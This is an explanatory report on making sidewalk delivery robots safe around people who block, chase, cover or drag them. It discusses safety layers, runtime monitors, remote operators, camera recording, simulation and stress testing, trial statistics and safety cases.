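| What happens | Planner | Safety layer |
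| --- | --- | --- |
| The coat lands | The camera images go black. The software loses track of the people nearby, forecasts an empty pavement and proposes driving on | Lidar readings fall to a few centimetres or disappear. The layer brakes and calls the operator |
| The person shouts | The speech recogniser gets a muffled sound and may produce the wrong words. The language model may propose a lecture about vandalism | It doesn't use sound, so the robot stays still |
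| The person drags the robot | The brakes hold the wheels, so the wheel sensors show no movement. The robot's position on the map is soon several metres wrong | The motion sensors show movement that the wheel sensors don't. The layer keeps the motors off and the brakes on |

With the coat over the robot, the planner wrongly treats the pavement as empty, while the safety layer reacts as if there were a wall on every side. The safety layer's mistake is harmless because it only keeps the robot still. The robot travels up to 0.8 metres under the coat before it stops, but its last distance check before the coat landed had already left enough room for that.

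This works only if the developer has accounted for how the sensors fail. Many lidars return no reading for anything closer than a certain distance, and poorly written software could treat that as open space. On a street, a working lidar always gets some readings from the ground or the walls, so the safety layer should treat no readings at all as a fault.

If a coat covers the robot's lidar, a second lidar wouldn't help, because the coat would cover that too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate components remain vulnerable to the same faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the problem. But even a mixture of cameras, lidar and ultrasonic sensors fails under a coat. The wheel sensors and the motion sensors inside the body still work, so the safety layer needs those too.

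A person dragging the robot away may be stealing it, or may have seen smoke coming from its battery and be moving it away from a doorway. The robot doesn't need to distinguish the two, because stopping, holding its brakes on and calling the operator is a reasonable response to both. This makes the rescue harder, because the person has to drag a 150-pound robot with its brakes on, but the operator can release them after hearing what the person is trying to do.

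When the coat comes off, the robot must work out its position again before it moves. It may now be standing in the road, while its map still shows it on the pavement.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

The safety layer can detect a coat because it blocks the sensors, but a large mirror that two people are carrying across the pavement is harder to detect. Lidar pulses bounce off the mirror, so the safety layer may measure the distance to a reflection and register open space where the glass is.

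A *runtime monitor* is meant to catch situations nobody foresaw. As *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines it, a monitor turns the robot's recent observations and actions into a single number that measures how much they differ from normal, successful runs. If the number passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar input can flag harmless things and miss dangerous ones. If it was trained in summer, the first snow of winter would probably set it off. If somebody walked up to the robot normally and then kicked it, the monitor probably wouldn't react until too late.

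A vision-language model could in principle judge whether something unusual matters, but it may take too long. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, warns that time spent diagnosing a problem may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels three metres in that time.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes two monitors that run at different speeds. The fast one scores every observation as it arrives. If a score is unusual, the slower one, a language model, determines whether the robot needs to respond, for example by switching to one of several prepared recovery plans. The robot's planner allows for the language model's delay. Waiting is easier for a delivery robot than for a car or a drone, because on a pavement it can usually slow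 down or stop.

The language model's answer also has to be right. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models label 34,912 moments from recorded robot journeys, some through crowds, as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. A moment counted as unsafe if the robot had touched something or come within a set distance of it, between 0.35 and 0.6 metres depending on the robot.

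The highest accuracy was 73%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 72%. The models detected at most about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe moments (1.06%). Adding lidar and movement data didn't solve this. The correct labels were based mainly on measured distances, so a few lines of ordinary code using the same measurements would have got nearly all of them right.

The models did better at giving warnings. If "potentially unsafe" counts as a warning, the best versions warned before 84 of 86 unsafe events. However, a model that called almost everything potentially unsafe would do that too, and most of the warnings came too early to be useful. The version with the best timing gave a useful warning for 19 events, warned too early for 49, left too little time to stop for 11, and missed 7.

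These were small models that can run on modest hardware, and larger or newer ones may do much better. Farooq and colleagues also used recordings, so a warning couldn't change what the robot did next. For now, it might be reasonable to use a vision-language model to make the robot more cautious, but the robot shouldn't rely on one to know when to stop.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something helpful in response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. They saved each run at many points, then restarted it from those points to see what would have happened with a different response. They did this 128,340 times.

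One response was to stop and start the task again. This saves time if the robot was going to fail, but wastes a good attempt if it wasn't. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile. In simplified form:

break-even false-alarm rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × d × saving per failure caught ÷ cost per false alarm

In one test, p, the share of runs that fail, was 13.7%, and d, the share of failures that the monitor catches, was 88%. If a restart counts as a loss of one unit, each failure caught early saved about 0.09 units, and each false alarm lost about 1.24. The monitor would therefore have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers had tuned it for a 5% rate, and in the test it reached 7.25%, so ignoring the monitor would have led to a smaller loss.

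Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would have to limit false alarms to 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. These figures depend on the assumption that a restart costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. They come from simulations in which robots failed only by running out of time and nobody could get hurt.

The formula allows more false alarms when a delivery robot's response is cheap. Suppose, using invented figures, that one trip in 500 involves an unfamiliar danger, the monitor catches half of these dangers, and responding to one saves $1,000 on average. The monitor then saves an average of $1 per trip. If a false alarm makes the robot abandon a $20 delivery, the monitor breaks even with false alarms on about 5% of the other trips. If a false alarm only slows the robot for a few seconds, at a cost of 10 cents, the monitor breaks even at ten false alarms per trip.

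A mediocre monitor can therefore be worth having if the robot can switch to a safe state with little disruption. Without such a state, even an accurate alarm achieves little. In one of the simulations, only 14 of 66 failed runs included a point where the arm was reasonably likely to succeed if it carried on. When the researchers added a recovery movement (pause, let go, pull back and try again), the number rose to 34. The same movement made things worse in some other tests, so developers have to test each response in the conditions where the robot will use it.

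### Manners and stress

Anderson and Shumailov became interested in hostile encounters after a food-delivery robot seemed hostile to Shumailov near the Berkeley campus. The robot's screen showed a smiling face throughout the encounter. When he tried to walk past, it accelerated and bumped into him, and it kept doing so as he tried to avoid it, until he stepped off the pavement.

He had no way to tell the robot that it was frightening him. Anderson and Shumailov argue that people and animals avoid most fights by signalling what they intend, and that robots will need an equivalent. A robot should apologise when it bumps into someone. It might also respond to an agreed hand sign that means "go away", which would be simpler than recognising anger from a distance. This is a good idea, but the robot's retreat would need the same two- or three-metre limit as before, or pranksters could use the sign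 to send it into the road.

One proposal, the *Taboo Trap*, deals with people who deliberately fool the robot's software, for example with a specially designed T-shirt or chalk marks on the road. It is based on the argument that detecting such attacks is much easier than building a model that withstands them all. The developer trains a neural network never to produce certain internal values. If one of these "taboo" values appears later, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the robot can switch to a more cautious mode. Each robot can have different taboos, so a trick that works on one may be detected by another.

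An attacker can also try to slow the software down. Anderson and Shumailov report that carefully chosen inputs can make language systems hundreds or thousands of times slower. They recommend a strict time limit, so the switching rule rejects any proposal more than 0.3 seconds old.

The paper compares the cautious mode to an animal's stress response, which helps in an emergency but does harm if it never ends. Somebody could cause this harm deliberately by filling an area with misleading inputs to keep every robot there in its cautious mode, an attack the paper calls *stress jamming*. The paper leaves the solution to future research and doesn't test any of these ideas on a robot in the street.

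People could stress jam a delivery robot without specially designed T-shirts, because standing close to it is enough to keep it in fallback. The developer can at least make sure that any extra caution triggered by an alarm is temporary. If one prank in the morning made the robot stop for everyone until the evening, the robot would obstruct far more people than the prankster did.

### The remote operator as a component

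Remote operators respond after a delay, can handle only so much at once and can fail, so they are better understood as one part of the system than as the final safeguard companies sometimes describe. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that the robots' apparent autonomy depends on a scattered group of workers, including people who monitor the robots and café staff who carry the food out and load it.

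*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. A company with hundreds of robots can't afford to have somebody watch each one, so the robot has to call an operator itself. It should do so after any contact, lift or fall, when a sensor is covered, when it has waited longer than its limit, and whenever it is stuck in a road or on a railway line. It should also have a large button that lets passers-by call the operator, since they may notice a problem that the software doesn't.

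A remote operator can't prevent most collisions because of the delay. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes a second to react and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels more than two metres before it starts to brake, and a runner covers six. The safety layer also has to check the operator's commands just as it checks the planner's, especially when the robot is reversing. In her Arizona lawsuit, the parking attendant alleges that an operator may have steered the robot into her.

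While an operator is driving, the robot should require a fresh command several times a second and switch to its fallback if none arrives, so that it doesn't carry out an old instruction after the signal drops. A robot without a connection also can't call for help, so the company's computers should raise the alarm when they stop receiving its signal. Meanwhile, the robot can show a phone number on its screen.

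**Workload.** *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates one operator's workload by multiplying the number of robots by the time each needs help, then dividing by the time each runs. One laboratory robot needed 45 seconds of help in about 32 minutes, so ten of them would keep an operator busy 24% of the time. Across the paper's four tasks, the figure ranges from 8.5% to 31%.

Those averages don't show how long a robot might wait. Suppose one operator handles ten delivery robots, and each needs help 2% of the time. If the calls are independent, a robot that calls has about a 17% chance of finding the operator busy. But a storm or a crowd leaving a stadium can affect all ten at once. If they all call together and each call takes 90 seconds, the last robot waits 13 and a half minutes, almost as long as the Coco robot stood on the tracks in Miami before the train came.

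The company therefore needs spare operators and a fixed order for answering calls. Calls about injured people come first, along with calls from robots on roads or railways, followed by calls from robots blocking somebody's way. Calls about stolen food can wait. Every robot also has to be able to stay safe by itself until an operator answers.

An operator's attention is limited even when there are only a few robots to watch. Zhou and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people watching videos of two robots working at the same time, and found that what drew their attention varied from person to person. They suggest adapting the robots' behaviour to the operator, so that a robot doing something routine doesn't distract the operator from one doing something risky.

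A human operator can do things the robot can't, such as asking people what they want and understanding the answer, negotiating with a protester, taking instructions from a police officer, calling an ambulance or warning a railway company. The operator can also accept responsibility on behalf of the company that runs the robot, which matters to someone the robot has just hit.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that human intervention gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. If someone throws a coat over the robot, an operator who connects to it sees a black screen, so the software should also show video from the 30 seconds before the coat landed. If someone near the robot shouts that its battery is smoking, the operator needs permission to release the brakes without asking a supervisor first. An operator in an office can't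 put a fallen robot back on its wheels, so the company also needs people nearby who can.

### What the cameras keep

The 30 seconds of video that help the operator also show everyone walking past. Local officials said some residents feel watched by the robots, according to the New York Times report reprinted in The Business Times. In the statement about its remote operators that Fox News quotes, Avride doesn't say how long it keeps the recordings or who else can see them.

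A robot needs cameras to drive, but it doesn't need to keep most of what they capture. It can store the last five minutes in memory and continually overwrite them. If it detects contact, a lift, a fall or a covered sensor, it saves those five minutes and the next five. In the earlier example, 498 of 543 pursuit alarms were false, so if the robot saved video for each one, more than nine in ten recordings would show people who were only running. The robot should delete recordings of pursuit alarms within a day unless an operator has marked them as incidents.

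Sound needs stricter limits than video because microphones can pick up private conversations between people out of view. The robot can listen for the word "stop" without storing anything, and save sound only after contact or when an operator is speaking to someone.

The operator needs to see the live scene, and an investigator may need the saved recording, but most other employees need neither. Engineers improving the software can usually work with blurred faces and number plates. The police should get a recording when the company reports a crime or the law requires it, but they shouldn't have a permanent connection to the cameras, because that would let them use every delivery robot for surveillance.

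Robots can share useful information without sharing pictures of people. Coco says its robots scan pavements and pass the data to an app that helps visually impaired people avoid obstacles, according to the same New York Times report. Warning someone about a scooter lying on the pavement requires its location, but not images of passers-by.

Deleting recordings quickly can also protect the company from claims by people its robots hurt. If a robot bumps into someone without detecting it, the video is deleted five minutes later. Li Gordon-Washington needed half a day to report her collision. The robot should therefore log its speed, commands, measured distances and switches to fallback separately, and keep that log for perhaps a month. It would contain no faces or voices, but it could show that the robot was moving when somebody says it hit them.

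The button for calling the operator should also save the video, so that a person who has been hit can preserve the evidence on the spot. They should get an incident number and a copy of the recording, with other people's faces blurred. Anderson and Shumailov say they would rather complain about a robot through a channel that its owner doesn't control. A copy of the recording would let people do that, even if the company disputes their account.

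## How can developers test these responses?

To find faults before a robot hits anyone, developers can look in simulation, in trials with actors on a closed site, in supervised pilots on real streets, and in the records of robots already at work. Each step costs more than the one before and exposes more people to the robot, so it is best to find as many faults as possible in simulation.

Developers can simulate thousands of encounters overnight without hurting anybody. But the people in most simulators are far more polite than real people, which makes the results less reliable.

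### Crowds that make room

Many simulators move their pedestrians by a rule called *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), under which two walkers on a collision course share the effort of avoiding each other. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) explains that the robot counts as one of the walkers by default, so the pedestrians cooperate with it and never actively cause a collision. A robot that drove straight at people could do well in such a test because they would get out of its way.

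One planner in *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) had no collisions in PEDSIM, a simulator whose pedestrians make way for the robot. When tested on recordings of a real crowd, it was unsafe in 34 of 181 runs and sometimes froze. Recorded people can't step aside for a robot that wasn't there, which makes that test too hard, just as PEDSIM's is too easy. The planner's performance on a street probably lies between the two results.

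Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, measured how much pedestrians' politeness towards a robot matters. They simulated 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square and used several planners to steer a robot through the crowd, with 1,250 runs for each combination of planner and crowd type. The pedestrians always avoided each other, but in some crowds they ignored the robot.

ORCA can steer both pedestrians and a robot. BRNE, which uses game theory, is also built on the assumption that people will avoid the robot. GenSafeNav, the learned planner from *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, adjusts its safety margins as the robot moves. RCRA is the researchers' own method. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal, and the second is the share that ended in a collision. In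 the remaining runs, the robot ran out of time.

| Planner | Everyone makes room | Half make room | Nobody makes room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORCA | 93.1% / 0.7% | 83.7% / 11.8% | 66.4% / 29.2% |
| BRNE | 86.8% / 2.4% | 43.4% / 53.9% | 23.0% / 76.0% |
| GenSafeNav, trained among people who make room | 99.2% / 0.8% | 82.4% / 17.6% | 59.5% / 40.5% |
| GenSafeNav, trained among people who ignore it | 100% / 0% | 98.6% / 1.4% | 97.2% / 2.8% |
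| RCRA | 99.3% / 0.7% | 96.1% / 3.9% | 95.5% / 4.5% |

The version of GenSafeNav trained in the polite crowd almost never hit anybody there, but among people who ignored it, it had a collision in two runs out of five. A developer who tested only in the polite crowd would probably choose this version, because it was also faster there, arriving in 10.7 seconds when the more cautious version took 16.2.

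RCRA is meant to combine the two. It starts from the cautious version and adds a small learned correction that makes the robot more assertive. A second network uses about two seconds of each person's movement to estimate whether they are responding to the robot. The more the people nearby seem to be making room, the more of the correction the robot uses.

The estimates were right 85% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, they scored 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

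RCRA is faster than the cautious GenSafeNav, but it had more collisions in every type of crowd. Over the five types that Santjoko and colleagues tested, RCRA collided in 4.0% of runs on average, compared with 1.6% for GenSafeNav, and saved less than three seconds on a 16-second trip. A delivery robot meant to put people before the delivery should use the cautious version. The published figures don't show how many of these collisions happened while the robot was moving, which a developer would need to know to judge passive safety.

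The researchers also tested three of the planners on a real wheeled robot, which had to reach a point five metres away past three virtual pedestrians, one of whom ignored it. RCRA succeeded in all 30 runs, and the version of GenSafeNav trained among polite people succeeded in 23 of 30. Santjoko and colleagues told the robot who would make room, so it didn't have to work that out. They also ran demonstrations with real people, who followed instructions.

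### Simulating people who block or chase

Ignoring a robot is different from chasing it. Before testing their estimator on recordings, Santjoko and colleagues removed 18 of the 226 people because they had been drawn towards the robot, and the method has no category for them. RCRA also gives each person a weight based on distance and direction. The weight is zero for someone directly behind the robot, so a person running up from there wouldn't make it more cautious.

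A few simulators include people who get in the robot's way. *HuNavSim* (2023) has a "curious" type who walks slowly up to the robot and loses interest after 30 seconds, and a "threatening" type who blocks the robot by walking in front of it until they get bored. Because both types eventually lose interest, a robot that simply waited forever would pass a test against either. To represent Carolyn Marvin, the developer has to change the settings so that the person takes a quarter of an hour to get bored.

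Test results depend on who the pedestrians are, even when they mostly cooperate. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions as 600 invented people and turned the answers into walking speeds, reaction times and other settings. They compared three planners in pairs. Putting the same 202 people under a deadline reversed 8.6% of the rankings by the robot's travel time, but 22.4% of the rankings by how long the robot delayed pedestrians. A company that measured only its own delivery times would miss most of this effect. The researchers don't claim that their invented people represent any real city.

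A simulated robot also differs from a real one. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) added patches of noise to the camera images of a small simulated rover steered by a neural network, then repeated some of the tests on the real rover. When the simulation predicted a failure, the real rover failed 95% of the time, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures. Nobody has tested whether these figures hold for people who block or chase a robot. If they did, nearly every failure in simulation would be worth fixing, but simulation would still miss about a third of the real failures.

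### Searching for the mildest failure

Testing random encounters is a slow way to find rare failures. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes an alternative called *falsification*, which uses an optimiser to search for them. The software picks an input, runs the simulation and calculates a score that is negative if the robot broke a safety requirement. It keeps changing the input slightly and rerunning the simulation until the score is negative or time runs out.

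In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used a related method to test a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, a search algorithm set the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensors. It lost a few points for each unlikely choice and more than 10,000 if the run ended without a collision, so it learned to cause collisions through the most likely events it could find. The researchers already knew that the car ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road, and the algorithm exploited this.

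To search for dangerous pursuers, a developer can describe each one with four numbers:

- **Speed:** how fast they run.
- **Delay:** how long they wait before setting off after the robot comes into view.
- **Angle:** the direction they come from.
- **Persistence:** how long they keep going once the robot has stopped.

For passive safety, the score is the smallest gap between the person and the robot while the robot is moving. Once the optimiser finds a pursuer who makes contact, it searches for a slower or less persistent one who also does. Mild behaviour is more common than extreme behaviour, so the failure caused by the mildest pursuer is usually the most urgent to fix.

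Suppose a fault stops the robot from detecting anyone more than two metres away on its left. As in the earlier examples, the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It takes 0.85 seconds to stop, including a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and travels 0.7 metres before stopping.

| Where the person comes from | Slowest speed that reaches the robot before it stops |
| --- | --- |
| Behind and to the left (135° from straight ahead) | 3.0 m/s |
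| Directly from the left (90°) | 2.5 m/s |
| Ahead and to the left (45°) | 1.9 m/s |

The optimiser might start with someone sprinting from behind, but it would end with someone walking very fast from ahead and to the left. That person could be hurrying out of a shop with no interest in the robot.

The developer has to define failure carefully. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that automated searches for failures tend to produce ones the vehicle couldn't have avoided and to repeat the same kind. A search for any contact with a delivery robot would have both problems, because a fast runner can always touch it. Counting only contact while the robot is moving removes those cases, and rewarding the search for finding different kinds of failure helps with the repetition. The simulated people also have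 to behave plausibly, which rules out someone chasing the robot at 15 m/s. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) treats plausible human behavior as the central difficulty.

The person's persistence matters for other requirements too. A robot allowed to retreat up to three metres from an approaching person is safe from herding only if that limit covers the whole encounter. If the software resets the limit each time the person pauses, a patient person could herd the robot into the road three metres at a time. A developer might miss this when reading the code, but a search that varied the person's persistence and scored the robot's distance to the kerb could find it.

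Developers can also use the search to choose where to test blocking. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried an obstacle at every point along a robot's route and kept the one that lengthened the route most. In a simulated warehouse, this delayed the robot by 36% on average, and the chosen points were mostly in narrow passages and at corners. On a real legged robot, the delay was 10 seconds in a tunnel and almost nothing at a simple turn. The obstacles existed only in the robot's map, but a developer could use the same calculation to find where one person could delay a delivery longest.

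Every failure should become a *regression test*, which the developer reruns on each new version of the software to check that the fault hasn't come back. Slight variations of each test are worth keeping too, because a fix may work only for the exact case that prompted it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a version of the search that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. A developer could run it on the old and new software to search directly for cases where only the new version hits a pursuer.

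### Scenarios written by language models

An optimiser can vary only the numbers it is given, so it can't test what happens when someone throws a coat over the robot unless a developer has added coats to the simulator. A language model is trained on text about coats, shopping trolleys and balloons, and might suggest combinations that the developer hadn't thought of.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built a system in which language models write the tests. It runs on one laptop and works in a loop:

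1. One model reads descriptions of the environment, the robot and its safety requirements, and writes four scenarios in a structured format.
2. A second model criticises each scenario, and the first revises it. The researchers use two different models because a single one was too inclined to approve its own work.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and a simulator runs the scenario.
4. If the robot did badly, for example by failing at least 5 of 50 attempts, the first model writes variations on that scenario. Otherwise it writes something unlike the recent ones.

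One study tested a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles round a circular room while avoiding obstacles. Over 512 scenarios with 50 attempts each, the robot succeeded less often and had more collisions than in 512 random layouts. The worst scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near its starting point. In one of these, it had 144 collisions in 50 attempts.

The most worrying result for delivery robots came when obstacles boxed the robot in. It couldn't recognise that it was trapped, so it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle out of the way. If the obstacles had been a ring of children, like the one in Philadelphia, pushing through would have meant driving into a child.

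The comparison with random layouts is less impressive than it looks, because the language model usually chose the largest numbers of obstacles and tiles that the rules allowed, and sometimes more obstacles than that. Random layouts with the same numbers would have been a fairer test, since crowding alone makes a room harder. The model also covered less of the room than random placement did, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

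All the obstacles stood still, and there were no people. To use the method for blocking and chasing, a developer would have to turn each story into movements. The developer could easily write "A child hides behind the robot while a parent calls from in front", but would also have to decide how fast the child runs.

### Actors on a closed site

Developers can test the real robot's brakes, sensors and loudspeaker on a closed site, with wet leaves on the ground if necessary. They should start with dummies, including child-sized ones, pulled into the robot's path at running speed. People should take part only after the robot has stopped for the dummies every time. In tests with people, the robot's speed should be limited at first, and a supervisor should hold a stop button.

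Actors can then block the robot, follow it, shout at it, cover it with a coat and lift it. They should include wheelchair users and people with dogs on leads. Developers should give some actors no script and offer them a prize for making the robot break one of its requirements, because scripted tests cover only the behaviour that the scriptwriter thought of.

Trials with actors can't show what an angry or frightened person would do next. An actor knows that the robot is supposed to stop, doesn't want its cargo and goes home when the trial ends. If an actor loses interest after the robot has stood still for half a minute, that is very weak evidence that a teenager filming the robot would do the same.

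### How many clean trials are enough?

If a robot fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 4.9%. A robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore probably fail at least once in 300 trials, so a developer who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

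In general, if a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) gives the exact formula, which doesn't depend on how complicated the robot is.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 5 minutes each |
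| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The 30 clean runs of RCRA on a real robot are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes one team most of a week, but ruling out 1 in 100,000 would take the same team 12 years. If people interfere with a large fleet's robots 1,000 times a day (an invented figure), a 1% failure rate means ten failures a day, while 1 in 100,000 means about one every 100 days.

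A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The developer can't fix the fault and delete that trial, because the repaired robot is a different robot and has to start the trials again. The trials also have to be new to the robot, because passing them proves little if the developer tuned it on the same 300. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) accounts for developers who have already tuned a system to pass.

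Developers can check a single repair in far fewer runs if the test makes the fault appear more often. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book about software, gives the example of a bug that appears in 1% of runs. Confirming a fix with 99% confidence takes 458 clean runs, but only 13 if a targeted test makes the bug appear in 30% of runs. A failure search can supply such a test. However, 13 clean runs show only that the fix made some improvement, not that the fault has gone.

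### When the street differs from the test

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are a fair sample of what the robot will meet. Suppose 98% of real encounters are of kinds the developer tested 300 times without a failure, and the other 2% are of kinds nobody thought of. The robot might fail in all of those. The developer can then claim only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and even 300,000 more trials of the familiar kinds would lower that limit only to 2%.

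The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred runs with the same two actors on the same dry afternoon are closer to a few independent trials than to 300, because the robot will probably repeat whatever it gets right with those actors.

It helps to record both how often the robot failed and which situations the tests covered. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists two measures of coverage: how much of the range of possible disturbances the tests included, and how many of the system's reachable states they visited. Both measures leave out disturbances that nobody has described.

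People also change their behaviour once they have seen how the robot responds. If a coat makes it do something funny and a video of this draws two million views, more people will use coats to get the same reaction. The failure rate then rises even though the software has not changed.

### Supervised pilots

In a pilot, the robot makes real deliveries while an employee walks nearby with a stop button. Passers-by have their own reasons for what they do, so developers can measure things they couldn't with actors, such as how long people block the robot and how many follow it when it turns back.

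The employee's presence distorts the results. In the Osaka shopping complex, children abused the robot mainly when no adults were near, so a robot with an employee visibly watching it will probably be abused less than one on its own. An employee in ordinary clothes standing 20 metres away would distort the results less. But the stop button would then need a reliable radio link, and the employee would be too far away to pull a child back, so developers should increase the distance only after many days without incidents.

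Pilots are also too small to reveal rare events. At Serve's rate of 11 incomplete deliveries in 10,000, a pilot of 1,000 deliveries would have about one, and it might be caused by a broken kerb rather than a person. In a pilot of a few weeks, robots will encounter a lot of short-lived curiosity but probably not someone like Marvin, who was still blocking robots seven months after they arrived.

### Monitoring in use

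Only robots in daily use meet enough people to reveal the rare cases. Developers can use the robots' movement logs to check the assumptions behind the safety proof. If they assumed that people run at up to 4 m/s, the logs will show how often somebody near a robot ran faster. Developers should calculate rates per encounter, because a rate per delivery changes with the number of people on the street.

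Developers can estimate the total number of contacts between the robot and people by comparing its logs with people's complaints, even though the sensors miss some contacts and people don't report them all. Suppose the logs contain 40 contacts and people complained about 10, 8 of which are also in the logs. The logs therefore caught 80% of the contacts that people complained about. If they caught the same share of all contacts, there were 50, including 8 that appear in neither record. The true total is probably higher, because a hard bump is more likely than a light one both to trigger the sensors and to annoy the person enough to complain.

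New software can first run on working robots without controlling them, so that engineers can compare the actions it proposes with what the robots did and safely find any absurd ones. This can't show how people would have reacted to the new behaviour, so a few robots should then use it in a trial. The company should decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as a single contact between a person and a moving robot, because it will be tempted to explain away the first contact.

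### Is it acceptable to stage abuse?

Developers could imitate a street attack most closely by having an actor kick a robot on an ordinary pavement while researchers filmed the reactions, but the onlookers wouldn't have agreed to take part. The attack would probably distress some of them, as Garcia Goo and colleagues' videos distressed some viewers. Somebody might call the police, or confront the actor and get hurt. Others might come to see kicking robots as normal.

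Staged attacks therefore belong on a closed site, in front of adults who know roughly what they will see and can leave. If researchers need onlookers who don't know that the attack is staged, an independent ethics committee should decide whether what they would learn justifies the distress, and the researchers should explain everything to the onlookers straight afterwards. An actor who blocks a robot on a wide pavement for a minute, by contrast, upsets hardly anyone, so asking every passer-by for consent would be excessive.

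Children need more protection because they can't properly judge what they are agreeing to. Researchers need a parent's permission and the child's agreement, and should stop when the child wants to. They should never ask a child to hit a robot, because a child who believes the robot feels pain would learn from the request that hurting it is fine.

Developers can learn most of what they need about children in gentler ways. They can test the brakes with child-sized dummies and watch games of tag to see how fast children start, turn and double back. Researchers can also watch what children choose to do around a robot, if it moves slowly, it has no gaps that could trap fingers, and an adult is close enough to step in. Children will be less likely to abuse the robot with an adult nearby, so the study will underestimate abuse, but researchers should accept less accurate data to keep the children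 safe.

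## What argument can show that the responses will hold in use?

A developer who has done all these tests has a proof about stopping distances, a few hundred trials without a failure and some months of logs from working robots. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies putting thousands of robots on the street. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a *safety case* to make such decisions. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating context.

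### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

The passive-safety proof by Mitsch and colleagues covers every direction from which a person could approach, including untested ones. But it applies to a mathematical model, in which, in the earlier examples, the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and people move no faster than 4 m/s. Only tests can show how hard the real robot brakes, and only on the surfaces tested. Logs from the street can show how fast people run, but only after the robots are in use there.

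In a safety case, each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The proof shows what follows if its figures are right, the tests measure those figures, and the field data show whether they stay right. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, advise developers to use formal proofs with caution and always together with testing. *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case* (2025) similarly proposes combining proofs, simulation and physical experiments for a robot that inspects road verges.

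Combining proofs, runtime monitors and tests doesn't remove every gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several robot projects, including one to grasp debris in space. That project used all three, with faults deliberately introduced in the tests, but whether simulation results would carry over to the hardware was still an open problem.

### The eight stages of SACE

SACE is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while the robot is still in development. It has eight stages, and developers go back to earlier ones whenever they learn something new. Applied to a delivery robot, they would look roughly like this:

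1. **Operating context.** The developer describes what the robot does by itself, where it does it and whom it will meet.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** For each decision the robot makes, the developer lists what might really be there, what the robot might believe is there and what it could do. Some combinations could hurt someone.
3. **Safe operating concept.** The developer writes requirements for behaviour that can be observed from outside, such as being at rest before contact, and states how safe is safe enough.
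4. **Safety requirements.** Engineers turn these into requirements for each part, such as the range of the rear sensors, and check that the original purpose hasn't got lost on the way.
5. **Design.** They justify their main choices, such as which kinds of sensor back each other up.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They go through the design with a list of prompt words. "Less" might suggest that the software sees one child where there are two, and "other than" that it takes a crouching child for a bin.
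7. **Operation outside the context.** They work out how the robot will notice that it has left its operating context, and what it will do then.
8. **Verification.** They collect evidence that the robot meets the requirements, and explain why that evidence is sufficient.

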